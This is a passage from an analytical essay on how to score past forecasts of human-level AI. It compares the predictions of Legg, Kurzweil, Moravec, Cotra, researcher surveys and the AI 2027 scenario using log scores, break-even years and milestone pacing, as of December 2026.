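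exp(μ − σ²) = 15 and exp(μ + σ²/2) = 18

Dividing the second equation by the first gives exp(1.5σ²) = 1.2, so σ ≈ 0.349 and μ ≈ 2.83. The median wait is exp(2.83), or 16.9 years, which puts the median at about the start of 2027. The survival probability under Legg's forecast is 49.6% at the end of 2026. Moving the assumed starting point to 2000 or 2012 changes this probability by less than one percentage point.

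The 90% interval in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, 2018 to 2036, provides a check on this curve. It is close to the shortest interval that holds 90% of the fitted probability, which runs from about 2018 to mid-2037. It doesn't match the central 90% well, which leaves 5% on each side and runs from mid-2019 to 2040. Legg's interval holds between 87% and 89% of the fitted probability, depending on whether it includes all of 2036, so it fits the mean and mode if he gave the shortest range. Brehmer and Gneiting showed that this kind of range can't be scored fairly, so it is safer to score the whole curve.

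The curve is also consistent with Legg's explanation that the probability he gave to 2030 to 2040 pulled his mean above his mode, since it puts about 27% in those years. It is less consistent with his 2011 interview, where he gave a 10% chance of a date after 2050, compared with less than 1% under the fitted curve. A straight line between his interview answers for 2018 and 2028 gives a survival probability of about 58% at the end of 2026, for a score of −0.54, compared with −0.70 from the curve.

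A forecast's score means little unless it is compared with another forecast's, so this section uses two invented late forecasts for comparison. The first is the simplest late forecast, a constant hazard, meaning that the event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. With a median of 2060, again counting from 2010, that chance is about 1.4% a year. The second, more confident forecast follows a bell curve centred on 2060 with a standard deviation of ten years.

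| Forecast | Score at the end of 2026, with no arrival | Score if it arrives in 2028 | Score if it arrives in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's log-normal | −0.70 | −2.8 | −8.6 |
| Constant hazard, median 2060 | −0.24 | −4.5 | −5.0 |
| Confident bell curve around 2060 | −0.00 | −8.3 | −3.2 |

The scores are comparable only within a column, because the first column scores the probability of a range of years and the others score the probability of a single year. This is why Legg's score falls from −0.70 to −2.8 even if human-level AI arrives exactly at his mean. The gap between two scores in the same column shows which forecast did better. In the 2028 column, for example, Legg gave that year a probability of about 6%, and the constant-hazard forecast gave it about 1%.

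Legg's forecast now scores worse than both late forecasts, but it would score better than both if human-level AI arrived in 2028. It would score better than the constant-hazard forecast if human-level AI arrived any time between now and about mid-2040.

Until human-level AI arrives, forecasters who gave later dates always get better log scores. The confident forecast for 2060 has the best score in the first column, but it would have by far the worst if human-level AI came in 2028. A forecaster who gave no chance of human-level AI ever arriving would have a perfect score of zero today, but that score would fall to minus infinity if human-level AI arrived.

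The interim score is still valid, because the late forecasters took a risk. If human-level AI had arrived in 2025, the constant-hazard forecast would have trailed Legg's by about 1.9. The fact that it hasn't arrived is weak evidence for the constant-hazard forecast, which gave a 79% chance of no arrival by now, compared with 49.6% for Legg's. That is a ratio of about 1.6 to 1, so someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally credible should now give the constant-hazard forecast about 61%. An arrival in 2028 would favour Legg's forecast by almost 6 to 1.

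The interim score also doesn't measure a forecaster's predictions for later years. Two people who each gave 50% to no arrival by the end of 2026 have the same score, even if one expects human-level AI in 2027 and the other in the year 3000 should it not arrive by then. A fair report therefore has to include the scores each forecaster would get under several possible arrival dates.

### Grading by interim milestones

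Another way to avoid waiting is to grade a forecast's predictions about earlier steps. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman during 2027. It includes dated predictions for test scores, company revenue, computing power and other measures, partly so that people can check them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, turned each measurable prediction into a pace of progress. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, so a rise in a test score that was predicted to take four months but took eight has a pace of 0.5. They averaged these paces and put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75%.

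The forecaster then lengthens the rest of the scenario's timeline to match. At 65%, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence moves from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moves it further, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The result depends on how the grader averages. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first, so that computing wouldn't dominate, and got between 58% and 66%. Weighting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because they had mainly been unsure how capable AI would be for a given amount of computing. That reason is sensible, but they made the choice after the results were in.

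One measure, the coding time horizon, is the length of coding task that AI completes 80% of the time. It advanced at 1.04 times the pace in a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. So the same measure was roughly on schedule or about a third too slow, depending on which prediction it was compared with.

The set of predictions has also changed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, gives a pace of 70% to 90%, after dropping the predictions for test scores in mid-2025 and computing in late 2025. It also reports that the forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI companies' own software research at the start of the scenario, one of the most important measures. The pace on this measure then looked very slow, but much of the shortfall came from that correction. The forecasters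 also regretted their choice of survey for measuring how much the public notices AI.

These differences matter because small changes in pace can shift the forecast by months. Kokotajlo estimated that fully automated coding would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at a 60% pace.

The pace of progress can also change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They attributed a 1.7-fold acceleration to AI itself, which put events five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. Anyone who had stretched the scenario's timeline to fit the slow pace of 2025 would have moved their forecast in the wrong direction.

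Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that when they published the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later. They should therefore have expected a pace below 1 on average, so such a pace doesn't by itself show that their forecasts were too early.

Milestones can also fail to distinguish rival views. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, people behind the AI 2027 scenario and critics who expect slower change agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. If two groups expect much the same in the years before strong AGI, checking their predictions for those years can't show which group is right about when it will arrive. The forecasting company FutureSearch saw many parallels between the scenario and real events, but pointed out that nobody can measure how many details of a story were right.

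The verdict can also depend on which tests the grader picks. The forecasters in Epoch AI's comparison underestimated AI on hacking and computer tasks but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, where they expected 88% and the best result was 81%. Todd offers a rougher correction for the heads of AI companies, saying that what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

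A similar calculation can be applied to an older forecast, Legg's "proto-AGI" prediction. He expected the system within eight years, and it took about 11 if Gato counts or 13 if it doesn't, so progress ran at 73% or 62% of the pace he predicted. If the 16 years from his prediction to his mean date of 2028 stretch in the same proportion, the new date is 2034 or 2038. This estimate rests on a single milestone, and such a correction can quickly go out of date, as the AI 2027 case shows.

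### The "always twenty years away" baseline

A forecast deserves credit only if it does better than a rule that needs no knowledge. Many forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, so an obvious rule is that it is always twenty years away. A grader can add twenty years to the year each forecast was made to get the rule's date, then find the break-even year as before.

| Forecast | Date given | Date from the rule | Break-even year | Which is closer |
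|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | 1988 | 1998 | 1993 | The rule |
| Moravec, 1999 | 2040 | 2019 | Mid-2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2029 | 2019 | 2024 | Kurzweil |
| Legg, 2009 | 2028 | 2029 | Mid-2028 | Open |

Kurzweil's date has already beaten the rule because he named a year thirty years ahead. Legg's mean date is only a year from the rule's, so even if it proved exactly right, that would be little evidence that his reasoning about computing and neuroscience had helped. His earlier prediction of 2025, held since about 1999, is more impressive by this test because the rule gave 2019 at that time and the break-even year of 2022 has passed.

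Legg has more to gain when the grader scores his probabilities. A constant-hazard version of the rule, with a median wait of twenty years from 2010, gives human-level AI about a 3.4% chance of arriving each year. This version scores −0.59 now, slightly better than Legg's −0.70. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, it would score −4.0 and Legg −2.8, because Legg concentrated his probability in the right decade and the rule doesn't concentrate it in any decade.

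The rule has a poor record over a longer period. Someone who adopted the constant-hazard version at the 1956 Dartmouth conference would have given only about a 9% chance that human-level AI would still not have arrived by December 2026. The rule is easy to beat over the whole history of AI, so it is a more demanding test for forecasts made since the 1990s than for earlier ones.

### Adjusting for how far ahead people forecast

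A five-year error is impressive in a forecast made forty years ahead but poor in one made six years ahead. A grader can adjust for this by dividing the error by the length of the wait, but the result depends on whether the grader uses the actual or the predicted wait. Gneiting showed that dividing by the actual value rewards forecasts that are too low, and dividing by the predicted value rewards forecasts that are too high. On Legg's fitted curve, his best single answer would be 2025 when dividing by the actual wait, 2029 when dividing by the predicted wait, and about 2027, his median, without dividing.

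Comparing the logarithms of the predicted and actual waits avoids this problem, because forecasts of half and twice the true wait then count as equally wrong. The median is then the best answer again.

The adjustment moves the break-even year when the forecasts were made at different times. In 1999, Kurzweil predicted a 30-year wait, until 2029. The 2023 survey of researchers predicted a 24-year wait, until 2047. If human-level AI arrives in 2038, both forecasts will be nine years off, but the actual wait will have been 39 years from Kurzweil's forecast and 15 years from the researchers'. Kurzweil's error is smaller in proportion, so the break-even year moves from 2038 to 2040.

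No formula can fully correct for what later forecasters had learned. The researchers surveyed in 2023 knew that human-level AI hadn't arrived in the previous 14 years, which Legg couldn't have known in 2009. For full distributions, a grader can start both forecasts from the same day by dividing the earlier forecaster's survival probability by the survival probability they gave for that day. Given no arrival by the end of 2023, Legg's curve leaves a 70% chance of none by the end of 2026, so his score over those three years is −0.36 rather than −0.70. The researchers gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, so they score about −0.11 or better. This adjustment removes the penalty for years before the survey, but it doesn't correct for the researchers having seen ChatGPT, so comparing forecasts within a cohort is still safer.

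### Changing the event

Every score so far depends on people agreeing when human-level AI arrives. A looser definition can reverse a result without any new evidence about the technology. If a grader accepted Jensen Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived in September 2026, Legg would score −2.7, well ahead of the constant-hazard forecast's −4.5. Under stricter definitions, including Legg's own, human-level AI hasn't arrived and he is behind.

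A stricter definition has less effect if AGI arrives soon. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028 and full AGI in 2034, the longest gap Legg expects, his forecast beats the constant-hazard forecast under either definition, by 1.8 for minimal AGI and 1.1 for full AGI.

The wording of survey questions shifts the break-even year more. If Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is compared with the 2023 survey's date for machines doing every task, the break-even year is 2038. If it is compared with the survey's date for every occupation, the break-even year is mid-2072. Using the occupation question therefore makes Kurzweil much more likely to be scored as the more accurate forecaster.

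Sometimes an event is so loosely defined that forecasters don't know exactly what they are predicting, as with the Turing test in the AGI-09 survey. According to AI Impacts, the survey's organisers suggested that a machine might hold a social conversation long before it could do science worthy of a Nobel Prize. If so, the attendees' median of 2040 could be far too late if passing the test requires only conversation, or too early if it requires that level of science.

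Conditions attached to a forecast have a similar effect. Legg assumed that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene, and the November 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies do impose such a slowdown, a late arrival wouldn't show that those forecasts were wrong. A grader would have to leave them unscored from that point, or estimate when human-level AI would otherwise have arrived.

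## The comparison worked through as of December 2026

The forecasters predicted different events. As of December 2026, AI systems have passed some versions of the Turing test, people disagree about whether human-level AGI exists, and no machine can do all the work people do.

### Which of the predicted events have happened

| Forecaster | Predicted event | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon | Machines capable of any work a person can do | Has not happened |
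| Moravec | A freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities | Has not happened |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes a demanding Turing test | Disputed, since AI has passed easier versions |
| Legg | "Roughly human level" AGI | Disputed, but not met by his own later definition |
| 2012–13 survey | A machine can do most professions as well as a typical person | Has not happened |
| 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Has not happened |
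| Cotra | Someone can afford to train transformative AI | Unknown until someone trains it |

Simon's and Moravec's events both require physical work, so success with language models can't settle whether they have happened. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reported that humanoid robots from the company Figure completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The robots tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. A trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole task, which most adults could do in nearly all of the trials.

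A version of Figure's model trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed only 9%. Hanson had asked Moravec whether faster computers would speed up the collection of knowledge. In this case, the robots improved because Figure had collected the right data, which a faster processor wouldn't have supplied.

Humanoid robots can already perform athletic feats, but Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) treats laundry as the real test. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported that companies were only starting to test the robots in homes in August 2026, and that experts expected wider adoption to take years. Moravec's date of 2040 is still 14 years away, so this doesn't yet show that his forecast was wrong.

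Kurzweil's event is closer. In a study published in May 2026, judges compared OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a real person and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Bradley (2026) reported in *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans* that another model was picked 56% of the time. Popular AI (2026) explained in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* that GPT-4.5 reached its score with a carefully written personality, and that models were more convincing when told to act like ordinary people instead of polished assistants. A score above 50% means that judges picked the machine as the human more often than they picked the person, so they were probably responding partly to its manner.

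Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, tested 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, and found that the gap between AI and people was narrowing. Kurzweil's wager with Kapor, which remains open, requires two-hour interviews, a harder test than any of these.

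### The view that human-level AI already exists

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI had arrived, citing language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality is separate from level of ability. He regards the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator as narrow despite its superhuman ability. He thinks predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can go on to do almost any other task.

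This is a good argument that language models are general. But human-level AI must also do tasks to a human standard, and the models of 2023 failed at much of what people asked them to do.

The case is stronger for the models of 2026. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, and scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. In November, AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

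Two researchers who worked on AGI before the term became popular told Musser that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing. That is a fair criticism of how the systems learn, but it doesn't affect whether they can do the work. Ben Goertzel said GPT-6 Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Human-level AI doesn't have to do more than a person can, so only the second of his objections counts against calling Astra human-level.

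AGI Society points out that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and that no single system has all the abilities that several systems have shown between them. For example, OpenAI solved a famous problem about fluid flow with an internal model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, and used Astra only to formalise and check the solution. The most reasonable verdict is that human-level AI hasn't arrived in a strict sense, and that whether it has arrived in a loose sense is disputed. The comparison below therefore assumes it hasn't arrived, then checks what changes if it has.

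The events in the researcher surveys are further away, because "every task" includes physical tasks. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense hasn't arrived either, since Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far.

### Forecasts compared with others from the same period

A verdict is settled once the break-even year has passed without human-level AI. The table uses each forecaster's date for human-level AI or, if they gave none, their date for the most similar event.

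| Period | Hardware-based forecast | Intuition-based forecast | Break-even year | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s–70s | Moravec (1978), 1988 | Simon, 1985 | Mid-1986 | Moravec, settled |
| 1960s–70s | Moravec (1978), 1988 | Minsky, 1992–1997 | 1990 to mid-1992 | Minsky, settled |
| 1960s–70s | Moravec (1978), 1988 | 1972 poll, 2022 | 2005 | The poll, settled |
| 1985–1999 | Kurzweil, 2029 | Database's AI researchers, 1988 | Mid-2008 | Kurzweil, settled |
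| 1985–1999 | Moravec (1990s), 2040 | Database's AI researchers, 1988 | 2014 | Moravec, settled |
| 1985–1999 | Kurzweil, 2029 | Yudkowsky (1999), 2020 | Mid-2024 | Kurzweil, settled unless AI had arrived by then |
| 1985–1999 | Moravec (1990s), 2040 | Yudkowsky (1999), 2020 | 2030 | Open |
| 2005–2013 | Legg (mixed), 2028 | AGI-09 survey, 2040 | 2034 | Open |
| 2005–2013 | Kurzweil, 2029 | AGI-09 survey, 2040 | Mid-2034 | Open |
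| 2005–2013 | Legg (mixed), 2028 | 2012–13 survey, 2040–2050 | 2034 to 2039 | Open |
| 2005–2013 | Kurzweil, 2029 | 2012–13 survey, 2040–2050 | Mid-2034 to mid-2039 | Open |
| 2016–2023 | Cotra (2020), 2052 | 2019 and 2022 surveys, 2060 | 2056 | Open |
| 2016–2023 | Cotra (2020), 2052 | 2023 survey, 2047 | Mid-2049 | Open |

In the earliest period, the hardware-based forecast beat Simon's by three years but lost to the other two. The 1972 poll did best. Michie (1973) published it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, although according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three quarters of the poll's predictions had not yet been shown wrong. Since 2022, that has been true of fewer than half.

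Moravec could object that his 1978 date assumed a crash programme, which nobody funded. If a grader accepts this and excludes the forecast, no dated hardware-based forecast of human-level AI remains from the period, so the comparison can't be made.

The two easy wins over the database's AI researchers mean very little. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the collection of 95 predictions, gives a median of 1988 for seven AI researchers who made forecasts before 2000. Many of them wrote decades before Kurzweil's 1999 forecast, so they could predict dates that had already passed when he made his. The same dataset gives a median of 2031 for eight futurists who made forecasts before 2000, but it doesn't separate those who used hardware trends from those who didn't.

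That leaves Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast as the only dated comparison from the right years. He knew the hardware arguments well, so a strict coder might class his forecast as mixed. The best settled result for hardware extrapolation is that Kurzweil's forecast beat Yudkowsky's, but that is a comparison with only one weak forecast.

Moravec's 1988 book can instead be compared with surveys from before and after it. The best-supported reading of its forecast is 2028 to 2038, with a midpoint of 2033. The break-even point is mid-2027 against the 1972 poll's forecast of 2022, and mid-2036 against the AGI-09 survey's forecast of 2040. Both comparisons are still open.

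In the 2005–2013 period, Kurzweil and the AI Impacts summary of the AGI-09 survey both give dates for a Turing test, so their events match more closely than any others in the table. If GPT-4.5's result counts as a pass, Kurzweil has already won, with an error of about three years compared with 14 for the survey. If the test must be as strict as the one in Kurzweil's wager, the comparison stays open until mid-2034 or until a machine passes.

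The result in this period depends heavily on which forecasters Legg is compared with. The wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines* lists a survey at a 2011 AGI conference in which nearly half of 60 participants expected AGI before 2030. In AI Impacts' dataset, the median for public forecasts since 2000 is 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. Legg's break-even year is therefore mid-2030 against the AGI researchers and mid-2039 against the others.

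AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a public forecast give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people in surveys. Legg and Kurzweil both volunteered their dates, which are 11 or 12 years earlier than the AGI-09 median. Some of that gap may therefore reflect who chooses to publish a forecast rather than anything to do with computing power.

Cotra's model gave an earlier date than the 2019 and 2022 surveys but a later one than the 2023 survey. If human-level AI arrives before mid-2049, the 2023 survey will have been more accurate than Cotra's model. But its respondents had seen ChatGPT, which was released after Cotra's forecast, so the 2019 survey is the fairer comparison. Davidson's 2023 version of the model gave 2043, which will be more accurate than that year's survey if human-level AI arrives before 2045.

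### Three possible arrival dates

The open comparisons depend on when human-level AI arrives. The table gives each forecast's error in years for an early, a middle and a late arrival.

| Forecast | Arrival in 2027 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 2040 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Kurzweil, 2029 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| Legg, 2028 | 1 | 7 | 27 |
| AGI-09 survey, 2040 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
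| 2012–13 survey, 2040–2050 | 13–23 | 5–15 | 5–15 |
| Cotra, 2052 | 25 | 17 | 3 |
| 2019 survey, 2060 | 33 | 25 | 5 |
| 2023 survey, 2047 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

If human-level AI is already here or arrives by 2028, Kurzweil and Legg would be far closer than the surveys of their time. Cotra would be 25 years off but still closer than the 2019 survey. Moravec would do no better than the AGI-09 attendees and worse than Yudkowsky, whose forecast of 2020 would be seven years off.

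The result is different if human-level AI arrived in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued. The most accurate forecast would then be the 1972 poll, which was based on judgement. Its median would be only a year off, compared with five years for Legg and six for Kurzweil. Yudkowsky would also beat Kurzweil, reversing a result listed as settled in the cohort table. The poll's success would owe a lot to luck, though, because its respondents chose among a few broad periods and one of them happened to end in 2022.

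If human-level AI arrives in the mid-2030s, the comparison will be close to a tie. An arrival in 2033 would favour Legg and Kurzweil over the AGI-09 survey, and an arrival in 2036 would favour the survey. Whether Legg and Kurzweil would beat the 2012–13 survey depends on which end of its range a grader uses. Moravec would have a smaller error than Kurzweil or Legg if the arrival came in 2035 or later.

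If human-level AI arrives in 2050 or later, the surveys of 2009 and 2012–13 would be much more accurate than Legg and Kurzweil. Cotra would be closer than the 2019 survey if it arrives before 2056, so a late arrival would count against the early hardware-based forecasts but not necessarily against the modern version.

Scoring probabilities instead of single dates gives nearly the same dividing line. The AGI-09 survey's medians were 10% by 2020 and 50% by 2040. Spreading the probability evenly between those years gives about 24% by the end of 2026, for a log score of −0.27, better than the −0.70 from Legg's fitted curve. Legg's curve gives every year until early 2036 more than the survey's roughly 2%, so it would score better if human-level AI arrived before then.

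Recent forecasts disagree on which case is most likely. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, a stricter threshold than human-level AI, would arrive before 2028. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, earlier participants had a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050.

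A grader shouldn't use these forecasts to decide which method is more accurate, because some of the early dates come from models based on computing power. Using those dates to grade hardware extrapolation would partly assume that the method works.

### How much the result depends on the grader's choices

The next table averages the errors of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg and changes one choice at a time. It compares them with the AGI-09 and 2012–13 surveys, using 2045 as the forecast from the 2012–13 survey. This comparison disadvantages Moravec, who made his forecast at least ten years before either survey, but no survey from his period exists.

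| Forecasts included | Arrival in 2027 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, Moravec read as 2040 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 22.7 |
| All three, Moravec read as 2010 | 6.7 | 12.7 | 32.7 |
| All three, Moravec read as 2030 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 26.0 |
| All three, Moravec read as 2050 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 19.3 |
| Without Moravec | 1.5 | 6.5 | 26.5 |
| Without Kurzweil | 7.0 | 6.0 | 21.0 |
| Without Legg | 7.5 | 5.5 | 20.5 |
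| The two surveys | 15.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

In every row, the hardware group wins if human-level AI arrives in 2027 and loses if it arrives in 2055. Squaring the errors before averaging doesn't change the winner in any cell. Only the results in the 2035 column depend on how a grader reads Moravec. The hardware group wins that column if the grader takes his forecast to be 2030 or 2040, and loses it if the grader uses 2010 or 2050. The 2010 and 2050 readings have weaker support in his texts, although *Timeline of AI timelines* uses 2010 for his 1988 forecast.

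The 2035 result is even more sensitive to the dates taken from the surveys. *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 2040 for the 2012–13 survey, which is the early end of that survey's range. With that date, the surveys' average error in the 2035 case falls from 7.5 to 5 years, making them more accurate than every version of the hardware group. The early and late results stay the same.

If Legg is classified as mixed, he counts toward neither side, and the row without Legg gives the result. Moving him to the intuition-based side lowers that side's average error to 10.7 years for an arrival in 2027, but Moravec and Kurzweil still have a lower average error of 7.5 years. Their average error is also lower for an arrival in 2035 (5.5 years against 7.3), but higher for 2055 (20.5 years against 17.3).

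Replacing the two surveys with the AGI researchers' public forecasts has a bigger effect. If human-level AI arrives in 2027, their median of 2033 will be six years off, barely worse than the hardware group's 5.3. Their median will be much better than the hardware group's forecasts if it arrives in 2035, with an error of two years, and slightly better if it arrives in 2055. These researchers may include Legg, and some may have used hardware trends, so this isn't a clean test either. But most of the hardware group's advantage under early arrival disappears when it is compared with people who also thought AGI was worth working on.

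A strict coder could go further and class Kurzweil as mixed, because his ten-year allowance for software was largely a judgement. AI Impacts similarly describes his later date of 2045 for the singularity as mostly hardware extrapolation combined with a guess. Moravec would then be the only hardware-based forecaster left. His date of 2040 is the same as the AGI-09 median, so the two forecasts would be equally accurate whenever human-level AI arrived.

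Few of the hardware-based forecasts are independent, because Legg, Vinge, Bostrom and Davidson all built on earlier ones. Up to 2013 that leaves two main lines of forecasts, Moravec's and Kurzweil's, and a third if Waltz worked independently of Moravec. Cotra's model adds another, but its date is more than twenty years later than Kurzweil's. If human-level AI arrives by 2028, the accurate hardware-based dates will therefore come from the one line that runs from Kurzweil to Legg.
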